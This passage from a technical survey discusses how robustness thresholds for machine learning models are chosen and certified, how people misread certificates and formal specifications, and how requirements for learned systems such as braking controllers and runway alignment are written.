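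The person who requests the test chooses two numbers. The first, α, is the highest acceptable risk. The second, ζ, is the highest acceptable probability of passing a model whose risk is above α. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Fix the attack, the norm and the radius ε.
2. Attack n images that the developers did not use in training, and count the successes.
3. Calculate a p-value, which measures how surprising so few successes would be if the risk were above α.
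4. Search for the attack settings with the highest p-value. The model passes if even that value is at most ζ.

Feng and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 ImageNet images, with α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. Their formula lets a model pass when the attack succeeds on about 80 of the images. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same design, and vision transformers did better than ResNets. Training against attacks generally helped but reduced ordinary accuracy.

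PROSAC connects a radius to a probability, but the user must supply the radius. Feng and colleagues explain that no test could control the risk if the attacker could choose any radius ε. PROSAC's guarantee covers one method of attack at one radius. This is narrower than Chen Feng's claim in an AIhub interview, *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025), that the method shows a model "can hold up under any kind of attack".

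An α of 0.10 is also 100,000 times the risk budget of 10^−6. Lowering α to 10^−6 would again require about 3 million images even if no attack succeeded, because the p-value would then be (1 − α)^n, as in failure-free testing. An attack adds to the risk only if the model originally got the image right, so a model that is always wrong has an adversarial risk of zero. Anyone who uses PROSAC to set a requirement therefore needs a separate requirement for accuracy.

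### Tolerating some failures within a region

Local robustness fails if a single input in the region gets a different answer. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, allow a small share of the region to fail. They call this share ε, but τ is clearer here because ε already stands for the radius. A model meets the weaker requirement if

(volume of the region with the right answer) / (volume of the whole region) > 1 − τ.

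The program draws random points from the region and counts the failures. The experiments limited the chance of wrongly accepting a region to 0.1 per cent. The method works on networks too large for most verifiers because it only has to run the networks.

The permitted changes can be much larger when full robustness is not required. For a small CIFAR-10 network, an existing verifier could usually prove full robustness only for changes of less than 2 brightness levels, although the network may be fully robust to larger changes. With τ = 0.001, 70 per cent of the regions passed for changes of up to 18.49 levels. For ResNet18 with τ = 0.01, more than 90 per cent passed for changes of up to 12.75 levels.

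The test can also reveal faults that accuracy doesn't show. Huang and colleagues trained several MNIST networks of similar design, including one with a standard normalisation step removed. That network was nearly as accurate as the original (98.41 per cent compared with 98.97), but its average ℓ2 radius at τ = 0.02 was less than half as large (1,068 brightness levels compared with 2,748).

Users can also decide which mistakes count. For one picture of a car, the radius at τ = 0.001 was 26.22 levels. It rose to 42.21 when "truck" also counted as acceptable, on the grounds that a self-driving car would avoid either vehicle.

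The share τ equals the miss probability in a risk budget only if real changes are spread evenly over the region. In the braking controller's widened region, about 3 per cent of inputs produce a command below 0.4, so the controller passes with τ = 0.05. All the failures lie in one corner, where the closing speed is lowest and the distance greatest. If most of the car's encounters fall in that corner, the car will brake too weakly far more often than 3 per cent of the time.

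An attacker deliberately looks for such corners. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses changes that all push the answer in the same direction. Networks they trained with random noise still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of attacked MNIST images, compared with 17.9 per cent for a network trained on attacks. Weakened robustness is therefore useful for sensor noise that resembles the random samples, but poor evidence of security.

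### Choosing a failure rate first

In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues reverse the usual order by first choosing an acceptable failure rate, σ, and then calculating the radius from it. For each image that the network classifies correctly, they find the critical radius, which is the largest radius at which the answer cannot change. The robustness margin is the radius that the critical radii of all but a share σ of these images reach. With σ = 0.05, 95 per cent of correctly classified images are robust at the margin.

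The simpler of the two methods sorts the critical radii from smallest to largest. With 200 images and σ = 0.05, the margin lies roughly between the 5th and the 17th smallest, at 95 per cent confidence. The other method assumes that the logarithms of the radii follow a normal distribution, so it needs fewer images. On three MNIST networks, it needed about 100 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, while the simpler method needed at least 200. When either method had too little data, it usually reported a tie instead of choosing the wrong network.

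Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that σ is easier to set than ε because experts already work with acceptable failure rates. This is an advantage when comparing networks, but their value of 0.05 comes from statistical convention, and they acknowledge that some tasks need a much lower one. A σ of 0.05 means that for 5 per cent of these images, some change within the margin could alter the network's answer. Such changes may be common or may never occur, so the network will not necessarily be wrong 5 per cent of the time. A buyer also cannot tell from the calculation whether a margin of, say, 0.03 is enough, because that depends on the changes the network will encounter.

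### Finding where the verdict changes

Developers can also find out which thresholds the model satisfies before choosing one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a search for the critical radius of one input. The search starts with a lower and an upper limit and tries a radius between them. A proof raises the lower limit, and a counterexample reduces the upper one. The search ends when the limits are close enough or time runs out. It can reuse information from earlier runs to save time.

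For the braking controller, take the square region around a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and require a command of at least 0.4. Starting with limits of 0 and 0.2:

| Radius tried | Weakest command | Result | Critical radius lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Proved | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | Counterexample | 0.1 and 0.15 |
| 0.125 | 0.425 | Proved | 0.125 and 0.15 |
| 0.1375 | 0.3875 | Counterexample | 0.125 and 0.1375 |

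This controller is simple enough for the engineers to calculate the strongest guarantee at every radius. At radius r, the weakest command is 0.8 − 3r, so each 0.01 increase in radius lowers the guaranteed braking command by 0.03. The engineers can then discuss whether they prefer a guarantee of 0.5 at a radius of 0.1 or 0.35 at a radius of 0.15.

For a large network, each point on such a map requires a separate run of the verifier, and some runs will time out. Faster verifiers would help, and Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced average running times by 17 to 30 per cent in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The boundary in their title is the point in a verifier's search where the remaining parts of the problem become small enough to prove, not a value of ε.

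### Whether the choice is a value judgement

No test or additional data about the network can establish that one hazard per 10^7 hours is acceptable. Passengers benefit from the car, while pedestrians bear part of the risk without having chosen it, so the two groups may want different limits. A limit ten times stricter would require 30 million tests instead of 3 million, which may delay a system that would have saved lives. People have to weigh the risk to each group against the harm from delay.

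Defenders of thresholds as engineering quantities can accept this, because only a few of the many numbers in most specifications express how much harm is acceptable. Once someone with the authority has set the hazard limit, engineers can calculate the allowance for each decision and get much of the rest from sensor records and track tests. This is a good answer for the braking controller, but it is incomplete even there, because smaller choices also involve judgement, such as requiring 95 per cent confidence instead of 99, or deciding that mistaking a car for a truck does no harm. The customary image radii have the weakest support, because they are based on neither a decision about acceptable harm nor measurements from where the model will be used.

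The evidence that would settle a disputed threshold depends on the source of the change:

- **Sensor error.** Engineers need long records of the sensor's errors, including the rare large ones, and a share of the risk budget to spend on them.
- **Weather in front of a camera.** They need to know how often each level of visibility occurs on the intended roads, and how the whole system performs at each level.
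- **An attacker.** No record of past conditions will settle this. The developers have to state what the attacker can alter, such as a sticker on a sign or every pixel in a file, and security specialists can challenge that assumption. Results at several radii are more useful here than a result at one.
- **A comparison of verifiers.** A customary radius is enough, provided that nobody presents it as a safety requirement.

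Sometimes the parties do not need to agree on an exact number. The braking controller meets its threshold of 0.4 at any radius up to about 0.133, so an engineer who wants a radius of 0.05 and a regulator who wants 0.1 can both accept the controller. If the regulator asks for 0.15, the verifier returns a counterexample with a and b both at 0.35, which means the car is closing at 14 metres per second on an obstacle 35 metres away. The engineer and regulator can then decide whether a braking command of 0.35 is strong enough in that situation.

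## Whether the people who rely on a certificate can tell what it means

The engineer and the regulator in the braking example can discuss a threshold because both know what the inputs measure. A buyer may see only one line in a supplier's report, such as "90% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255". This figure is invented and much better than any result described earlier for colour photographs, but researchers report real results in the same form.

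### What the statement promises

Suppose the supplier tested an image classifier on 10,000 photographs whose colour values run from 0 to 255. The statement then means:

- For 9,000 of the photographs, the model's answer was right and has a certificate.
- Someone could raise or lower any or all of the colour values in one of these photographs by up to 8 levels, and the answer would stay the same.
- For the other 1,000, the model was wrong or its answer has no certificate at this radius. A reader cannot tell how many photographs fall into each group.

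The 90 per cent is also an estimate for future photographs from the same source, give or take 0.6 percentage points, but the 9,000 certificates do not cover those photographs.

The percentage counts photographs, while the radius measures changes to a single photograph. Buyers who confuse the two, or who expect the guarantee to hold in other conditions, may draw false conclusions:

| A buyer might conclude that | Why this does not follow |
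|---|---|
| The model is right 90% of the time. | On unaltered test photographs it could be right anywhere from 90 to 100% of the time. With another camera or in other weather, it could do much worse. |
| 90% of attacks fail. | Attacks within the radius always fail on the 9,000 certified photographs and might always succeed on the rest. An attacker who can choose the photograph will choose one of the rest. |
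| The model copes with fog. | The fog in the earlier example changes the brightness of a pedestrian's coat by more than 70 levels. |
| If a new answer has a certificate, it is 90% likely to be right. | This depends on how many wrong answers also receive certificates. If 9,500 test photographs had certificates and 9,000 of those answers were right, the figure would be 95%. |
| The model is more robust than a rival with 80% at 16/255. | The radii differ. At 16/255, this model might score far below 80%. |

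### A radius without context

A buyer who avoids all these mistakes still cannot tell whether 8/255 is a lot. Cullen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a certificate of size 2. Every other genuine input in the data set may lie within a distance of 2 from the certified one, or none of them may.

A certificate with a radius of 2 is too large if the model's only input is a patient's temperature in degrees Celsius. Around a reading of 37, it also covers 39, so the model is certain to give a feverish patient the same answer as a healthy one. If the only input is an aircraft's altitude in feet, the same radius is nearly useless because it is probably smaller than the altimeter's error.

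A supplier could provide context by reporting how far apart genuine inputs are. For MNIST, a radius of 8/255 is about a tenth of the distance between the two closest test images, which is more informative to a buyer than the fraction alone. Cullen and colleagues also suggest using instance space analysis, a method for mapping which kinds of input a data set covers and which it leaves out.

### Can people check a formal specification?

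No published experiment appears to have asked buyers, operators or regulators what they think a certified radius means. Cullen and colleagues call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. The existing evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from experiments in which people judged whether formal rules would keep a robot safe.

Many researchers assume that people can check formal specifications easily. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

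Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, of whom 13 were familiar with formal methods. They used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measurements and time limits to the temporal logic described earlier. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with rules for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every route that obeyed the rules would win. A simple set of rules might be:

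eventually[0,20] (at the flag) and eventually[20,40] (at home).

The player must reach the flag within 20 steps and be at home at some point between steps 20 and 40. The player would win on many routes that obey these rules, but the rules do not guarantee a win because other routes that obey them run into a red player.

Participants could answer that the rules guaranteed a win, that the rules allowed a loss, or that no route could obey them. Each person judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and earned extra money for correct answers. Participants averaged 13.6 correct answers, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have averaged 33 per cent. But the rules guaranteed a win in half of the 60 cases, so a person who always chose that answer would have averaged 50 per cent, more than the participants did.

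Participants leaned towards approval. They were right more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped looking after they found one winning route. That is a serious mistake with any specification that begins "for every", because one good case doesn't show that the others are good.

Neither translating the symbols into English nor arranging the rules as a decision tree significantly improved the scores, although participants preferred the English version. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder. Familiarity with formal methods was weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28). The experts were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

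### Making people work through examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), a team that included Siu, tried a remedy from education in a follow-up also titled *STL*. They asked 55 people to judge ten sets of rules each for a similar game. Two groups had to draw routes to support their answers. They had to draw three routes that obeyed the rules and won before approving a set, or one that obeyed the rules and lost before rejecting it. For one of these groups, a program checked whether each route obeyed the rules. A control group judged the rules without drawing routes.

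| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the groups were small, with about 15 people each after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who had given up. The results for feedback are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16, so the method may still help. The overall average of 65 per cent can't be compared directly with the 45 per cent in the first experiment, because this time there were only two possible answers and guessing would have scored 50.

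Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect here. People also did not do significantly worse on inadequate rules than on adequate ones, so the bias towards approval is less certain than it seemed from the first experiment.

The routes people drew help explain why drawing did so little. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes broke the rules they were supposed to obey. But when the rules allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved the rules were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed them. These people understood the rules well enough to draw winning routes, but doing so did not lead them to a losing one.

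One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. A verifier similarly searches for a counterexample. Hurley and colleagues suggest that training people to look for such cases might help, and that lawyers or compliance officers, who do this for a living, might outperform experts in logic. No one has tested either idea in an experiment yet.

### Misreading "until"

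People also make mistakes when they write specifications. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic. Participants translated between English and logic in both directions, and judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula. Translating from English into logic produced by far the most errors, which is worrying because writing a specification requires it.

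Some of the errors concerned "until", as in the earlier example of the faulty sensor. Others involved leaving out "always" or adding it where it did not belong. Someone can also misunderstand "until" and still write a correct formula. In "x until y, and eventually y", the second half is unnecessary, which suggests that the writer does not know that "until" already requires y to happen eventually. In one round, participants worked without the tool that normally helps them check what a formula means, so they might make fewer errors in practice.

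Siu and colleagues report a study of Z, an older specification language, with similar limits. Students on a specification course recognised its symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time, but scored 63 per cent on operations with incomplete descriptions.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to certificates. A certificate may be easier to understand, because local robustness has a single condition and the rules in the game experiments combined several. But the players had a tutorial with practice questions and could see the whole grid, whereas nobody can picture every way of changing the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The problem that the two settings are most likely to share is understanding the word "every", since a buyer who imagines one attack that the certificate rules out may assume that it rules out the rest.

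### A similar number in data protection

The closest parallel to a certified radius is the privacy parameter in differential privacy. This method adds random noise to published statistics so that they disclose little about any one person. An algorithm A has the guarantee if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set R of possible results,

Pr[A(D) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in R].

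In differential privacy, ε is a limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, not a distance. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, and a higher ε means weaker privacy. Like a perturbation radius, ε is a number without a unit that describes a worst case. According to *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), giving users an ε without guidance on how to interpret it is "equally meaningless" to giving them no value at all, and the same could be said of a radius.

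*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) reports an experiment in which people chose ε themselves. Those who saw only the usual information chose widely scattered values, which suggests that they had no shared idea of a good one. Those who also saw how much risk each person in the data would face chose values closer together. But some who saw this risk as a summary chart accepted a high ε, possibly because most people in the data were still well protected. Certified accuracy can also hide risk to a minority, since the 10 per cent of photographs without a correct certificate could include most of the pedestrians at night.

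### Which explanations helped

*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations of differential privacy for an imaginary health app. In one experiment, 599 people each read one of six descriptions and answered five questions about it while they could still see it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the ordinary form of differential privacy, in which the company holds the original data. The three descriptions of this form focused on the definition, what could go wrong, and who receives which data.

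| Question about | Definition | Consequences | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers could learn | 19.3 | 87.2 | 51.1 |
| What employees could learn | 28.4 | 40.7 | 47.7 |
| What other companies could learn | 52.3 | 52.3 | 59.3 |
| The loss of accuracy | 27.3 | 14.0 | 48.8 |
| How useful the data are to other companies | 55.7 | 81.4 | 89.5 |

People learned what the text spelled out but did not reliably work out the rest. The description of consequences mentioned the risk of a data breach, and correct answers about attackers rose from 19.3 to 87.2 per cent. On the loss of accuracy, people did worse with this description than with the definition.

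Readers were also poor judges of their own understanding. In an earlier experiment with 280 people, only 13 per cent rated the descriptions hard to understand. Those who did mostly cited the words "noise" and "random".

In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tried to explain ε, which Xiong and colleagues did not do. The 963 participants were given a story about a staff survey. An employee wants to answer "no" when asked whether their manager supports them, but fears retaliation. The manager knows that everyone else will answer "yes", but will see only the number of "no" answers, with noise added.

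The true number is therefore 0 or 1, and the manager will suspect the employee if the published number is above 0.5. If the employee stays out of the survey, noise alone pushes the number above 0.5 in 50 × e^(−ε/2) out of 100 possible reports. If the employee takes part, the manager will guess correctly in all the remaining reports out of 100:

| ε | Reports that make the manager suspect an employee who stays out | Reports that make the manager suspect an employee who takes part |
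|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 in 100 | 52 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 39 in 100 | 61 in 100 |
| 2 | 18 in 100 | 82 in 100 |
| 4 | 7 in 100 | 93 in 100 |

One group read the two frequencies for a single ε as text, and another also saw them as rows of coloured icons. A third group saw five random sample reports for each choice. All three groups then answered two true-or-false questions about the risk. The odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as high in the text group, and 7.6 times as high in the icon group, as in the sample-report group. If half of the sample-report group reached a given score, about 82 per cent of the text group and 88 per cent of the icon group would reach it.

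People who saw the sample reports understood the risk less well than a control group whose story included no privacy protection, yet they were the most willing to take part in the survey. Five random numbers, some negative or fractional, gave them little idea of how often each outcome would occur.

Frequencies have limits too. People with better numerical skills scored higher, and *We Need a Standard* (2025), which works towards a privacy label based on expert advice, cites research in which less numerate readers often struggled with such explanations. Compared with an existing description without ε, frequencies did not make people feel that they understood the protection better, but people were more likely to feel that they had enough information to decide.

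A better explanation may also come too late to affect a decision. In *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022) told people they were deciding whether to share their real browsing history. Participants felt they understood the explanations but did poorly on questions about them, and fewer than a quarter changed their minds after reading about the protection. Most had already decided, often because they trusted the researchers or felt they had nothing to hide. In the staff-survey story, by contrast, people were less willing to take part when ε was higher, but that decision was hypothetical. A buyer who has already chosen a supplier may likewise pay little attention to the wording of a certificate.

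### Better ways to present a certificate

Most stakeholders may not need to understand the radius ε. Xiong and colleagues expect people to rely on experts to judge it, much as customers rely on experts to find faults in privacy policies that few of them read. This is reasonable for aircraft, where a regulator employs specialists. But the experts in the first game experiment were overconfident, so expertise in logic is not enough. Someone also has to decide whether the guarantee suits the application, and that person may be an operator with no training in verification.

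Stating the results as frequencies and listing what the guarantee leaves out would help such a reader. The invented certificate could read:

> We tested the model on 10,000 photographs. For 9,000 of them, its answer was correct and we proved that changing the photograph's colour values by up to 8 of 255 levels cannot alter it. Changes this small are usually hard to see. For the other 1,000, the model was wrong or we could not prove that its answer would stay the same. The guarantee does not cover fog, rain, or shifted or rotated pictures. It also does not show whether the model is right about a new photograph.

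The frequencies in this version describe the test set. As with the risk budget, a supplier cannot turn the radius into "x out of 100" without knowing how often changes of each size occur in use. Nanayakkara and colleagues could convert ε into frequencies because they specified what the manager knew and how the noise worked. Suppliers who compare several models should use the same total throughout, since people can mistake 1 in 10 for a smaller risk than 10 in 100.

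The results on data breaches support listing exclusions, but they also suggest that readers will not infer any that are left out. Since no list can include everything, a supplier would do best to start with the mistakes that buyers are most likely to make, which research would have to identify.

Examples at the edge of the guarantee are harder to assess. For the braking controller, the supplier could show the earlier counterexample at a radius of 0.15. For a photograph, it could show the original beside a version altered by 8 levels and a foggy version that the certificate does not cover. Hurley and colleagues propose using software to find such edge cases, but they have not tested this. The random samples in the privacy experiment did badly, and drawing routes did not clearly help. Neither experiment showed people cases chosen to mark where a guarantee ends, so the results do not rule out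 that such cases would help.

Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is adequate, instead of whether a single one is, so readers cannot simply approve what they are shown. A regulator could adapt this by asking a supplier for two certificates, one of them inadequate for the intended use, and having staff identify the inadequate one.

### An experiment that would decide between them

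Researchers could test these remedies on people who buy, operate or regulate models, with machine learning engineers as a comparison. Each person would read one of five versions of the same certificate:

1. the original line, "90% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255";
2. frequencies only;
3. frequencies and exclusions;
4. frequencies and examples at the edge of the guarantee;
5. frequencies, exclusions and examples.

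Participants would then say whether the certificate guarantees the model's answer in each of 20 situations, half of which it covers. For instance, the guarantee holds if someone changes every value in a certified photograph by 5 levels, but not if they change a single value by 20. The list of exclusions should omit some of the uncovered situations, to test whether participants understand the guarantee or merely look up the answer.

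Participants would also rate their confidence and decide whether to keep a radar backup, which would test Cullen and colleagues' prediction that certificates lead people to drop other safeguards. The researchers should give some participants a much weaker certificate, because people who understand the numbers ought to be more reluctant to remove the backup in that case.

If scores vary as much as in Hurley and colleagues' experiment, a study would need about 36 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two versions. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 140 people per version, or 700 in all.

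If exclusions improve readers' answers only for the situations listed, suppliers will need a different list for each application. If examples make readers approve more of the uncovered situations, suppliers should leave them out. Readers might also answer the questions correctly and still give up the radar. Better wording would then not be enough, and a regulator would have to require the backup. If the original line works as well as the other versions, there would be much less reason to worry about misleading certificates, at least for the kinds of people who took part.

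## Whether a general method for writing specifications is possible

Engineers specifying a new model can copy the form of an existing specification, but they still have to choose the property, input region and thresholds. A general method would let them derive those choices from a need stated in plain language, using steps that another team could repeat.

### The argument from the purpose of machine learning

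Sceptics argue that no general method for writing specifications can exist, because people use machine learning where nobody can state the rule. Anyone who could completely specify how to recognise a handwritten digit or a pedestrian, they say, would not need to train a model to do it. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) likewise call complete specification in advance unrealistic, because a learning system can encounter too many different conditions.

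The argument is strong for recognition tasks but does not cover every use of machine learning. For ACAS Xu, the original table was a complete specification, but the networks were still useful because they used less memory than the table. Other tasks are easier to check than to do. A program can quickly check whether a delivery route reaches every customer on time, even if finding such a route takes hours, so a company might reasonably train a model to propose routes.

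The usual reply is that engineers can still write a partial specification for pedestrian detectors and similar models. *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a NASA project in which a network uses camera images to guide an aircraft on the ground. The network's output must be an angle between −90 and 90 degrees, a requirement engineers can write without defining what runways look like.

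Engineers could add more properties of this kind. For a camera in the aircraft's nose, they might require that:

- the angle is between −90 and 90 degrees;
- a mirror image of the runway produces the opposite angle;
- a slight change in brightness alters the angle by at most 1 degree.

All three are sensible, but a network that outputs 0 for every image satisfies them. To exclude it, the engineers have to require the right angle for at least some images, and for that they need labelled photographs or a simulator. The reply therefore shows that useful properties can exist without a complete rule, but it gives engineers no way to decide when their list is long enough and no reason to set the limit at 1 degree.

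### How requirements arose in one public project

A method that starts from requirements also depends on somebody having them. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) studies a project in which most requirements emerged only after work on the model had begun. Brazil's national participation platform had collected more than 60,000 proposals from citizens, and the project team built a model to sort them by theme.

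The researchers examined all 43 project documents they could collect from January 2025 to March 2026, including code changes, presentations and meeting notes, and interviewed six people. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, of which the team had written down only 38. They describe seven patterns:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| The team offered AI before anyone had defined its use. | The team evaluated the themes before anyone decided how the platform would display them. |
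| Officials approved the work but did not make it a priority. | The team had to negotiate at length for graphics processors. |
| Nobody clearly owned the list of categories. | Stakeholders rejected a category list that had seemed nearly finished. |
| Values and resources acted as unwritten requirements. | Officials preferred an in-house model to a commercial product. |
| People discovered what they wanted by reacting to results. | Automatically generated themes threatened to overload managers, which strengthened the case for stable categories. |
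| Practical requirements appeared during integration. | The production servers had no graphics processors, so the model had to run without them. |
| Acceptance depended on judgement, and nobody tested the model in use. | Nobody evaluated whether the categories helped managers. |

The categories matter most for a formal specification, because an output condition for a classifier has to name the possible outputs. The team eventually adapted a government vocabulary. The former director of the body that requested the platform called this vocabulary the best available at the time, but "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". The team limited the output to two categories, although one engineer said that a proposal could belong to three or four.

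The project also had no agreed threshold. A political scientist on the team expected "a high hit rate" but said nobody had defined it. An engineer observed that presenting the F1 score did not help stakeholders understand what the result meant. The stakeholders looked at individual proposals and asked whether the theme made sense, while the project's coordinators also considered whether the system might damage the platform's credibility.

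An F1 score does not show which mistakes matter. Suppose two classifiers have the same score, but one confuses schools with universities and the other files proposals about domestic violence under housing. A manager would probably accept only the first. Ferreira and colleagues recommend that domain experts review a sample of results under an agreed procedure, with an explicit threshold and a plan for testing the model in use.

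The study covers one project, and its first author was on the project team and interviewed colleagues. The researchers had few documents from the government side and did not interview citizens. The team never attempted a full specification, so the study cannot show whether a more methodical team would have found the same requirements earlier.

### Requirements that contain probabilities

Even written requirements often don't fit the form "for every input". NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) translates requirements written in restricted English into temporal logic. Mavridou and colleagues analysed 770 requirements from missions and industrial projects that use AI and reduced them to 14 patterns. Most of the requirements contain probabilities, which FRET traditionally could not express. In one pattern, the software must estimate a quantity to within ±X with Y per cent confidence.

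In 2024 they were extending FRET with a field for the probability. In their example, an aircraft "shall with probability < 0.001 eventually satisfy" the condition that its turn exceeds a prescribed angle. In probabilistic temporal logic, this becomes:

P<0.001 [ eventually (turn > prescribed angle) ].

Writing a requirement this way can expose an ambiguity. Another of their examples requires a taxiing aircraft to stay within a set distance of the centre line 95 per cent of the time. Suppose it makes 100 journeys of 100 seconds each. It could stray for 5 seconds on every journey, leaving none free of errors, or for the whole of five journeys, leaving 95 free of errors. Both meet the requirement as worded. An engineer who uses the formula has to decide which one the requirement means.

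The extended tool does not provide the number 0.001 or a reason for it. To check such a formula, engineers also need to know how often the aircraft will meet each condition.

### Learning requirements from failures

If people discover what they want by seeing results, a method could produce failures deliberately and use them to improve the requirements. Bennaceur and colleagues propose such a method, called REAL. It starts from a standard formula in requirements engineering:

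D, S ⊨ R.

This means that if the assumptions D about the world are true, a system built to the specification S will satisfy the requirement R. A failure shows that at least one of the three needs to change. The team then repeats these steps:

1. Describe the possible situations by variables such as a pedestrian's size and the weather, and search a simulator for situations in which the system breaks a requirement.
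2. Discard unrealistic situations and group the remaining failures by cause.
3. Change the system, make the requirement more precise or revise the assumptions, and then search again.

Bennaceur and colleagues applied REAL to a simulated car that brakes when a standard detector, YOLOv5, recognises a pedestrian. The car consistently failed to brake for children. The researchers tried several repairs:

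| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detector | Accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.55 on a standard scale, but the car still braked too late at short distances. |
| Retraining on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the failed scenarios fell from 100 to 0 per cent in normal weather. |
| Retraining on 50 examples of failures | The detector hardly improved. |
| Gentle braking from 30 per cent confidence | Collisions with children fell from 100 to 8 per cent (2 of 25 runs). |

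There were few runs, and two collisions in 25 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 per cent. The researchers attribute the late braking to the larger detector's longer processing time, but the difference was only 1.6 milliseconds per image. A car moving at 14 metres per second travels about 2 centimetres in that time, so the late braking probably had another cause.

The experiment did turn a vague requirement into a more specific one that includes limits on visibility, response time and detector confidence. Engineers could use the variables from the search to define an input region of rendered scenes, as described earlier, but REAL does not produce a formula for a verifier.

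REAL's main weakness is that a team can also remove a failure by revising the assumptions. In the example, the researchers treated half-strength fog as realistic and extreme fog as a sign that they had not defined the operating conditions narrowly enough. Another team might have set the limit elsewhere and ended up with a different requirement. Bennaceur and colleagues leave that decision to stakeholders, but none took part in the study. The researchers do not claim that the search finds every failure or that the repeated steps reach a stable result. They also did not compare REAL with another method.

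### A checklist of concerns

PerSpecML helps at an earlier stage, when a team may not know what to ask. It lists 60 concerns related to 28 common tasks and groups them into five perspectives: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. In the Brazilian project, a checklist like this might have prompted someone to ask about the production servers before the team developed the model on graphics processors.

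Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, propose combining PerSpecML with AMDiRE, a set of document templates for requirements. Their example is a system that screens job applications. Its robustness entry, which lacks a verb, concerns performance "under input perturbations". The entry doesn't specify which changes to the application to consider or what effect on the result is acceptable, and a verifier would need both. One team might test spelling mistakes and another a change of name, and both could say they had covered robustness.

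### One requirement in a runway-alignment system

The Overarching Properties are a more ambitious attempt at a general method. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering them as a basis for certifying software that existing aviation standards do not suit. A developer has to argue that a product has three properties:

- **Intent:** its defined behaviour is what the stakeholders want.
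- **Correctness:** it behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown. The report was written for the FAA but is not FAA policy. Each of the system's three cameras has its own neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the runway. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and steers the aircraft.

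The requirement for the angle develops as follows:

1. Incorrect steering could make a safe landing impossible, so the researchers classify this failure as catastrophic.
2. The subsystem with the camera images must therefore compute the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's during approach and landing.
3. The network must compute this angle whenever it receives an image that has passed an input filter.
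4. The training data must include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions.
5. The flight management system must announce a failure if the three sets of estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

A formal version of the third step would look like this:

for every image x that passes the filter, |f(x) − θ(x)| ≤ δ.

Here f(x) is the network's estimate, θ(x) is the true angle and δ is the permitted error. The requirements give no value for δ. The input region is also undefined, because Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an abnormal image for the filter. Their test results do not help to set δ, because they combine the errors in distance and angle into one figure, which was about 3 to 4 for daytime images and 16 for night images.

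The researchers could have derived a tolerance from the aircraft's motion. At 30 metres per second, an aircraft that points 1 degree away from the runway's direction moves sideways by about half a metre every second. If the engineers know how far it may drift and how soon the system corrects it, they can work out an acceptable δ.

The fourth step concerns the training data, so a network can meet it and still give wrong angles. Paul and colleagues state that they did not assess the quality of this requirement. The fifth step contains the only threshold, 10 cycles, but does not specify the length of a cycle. The aircraft would travel 300 metres before the announcement if a cycle lasted one second, but only 10 metres at 30 cycles a second.

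"Disagree" is also undefined. Suppose two networks report 0 degrees and the third reports 5. One engineer might say the three disagree, while another might accept the majority value. If fog causes all three to make the same error, they will agree and the system will not announce a failure.

The requirements also omit the distance from the centre line, which the networks have to estimate along with the angle. They cover the approach, although the system's task begins after touchdown and the training images show an aircraft already on a runway.

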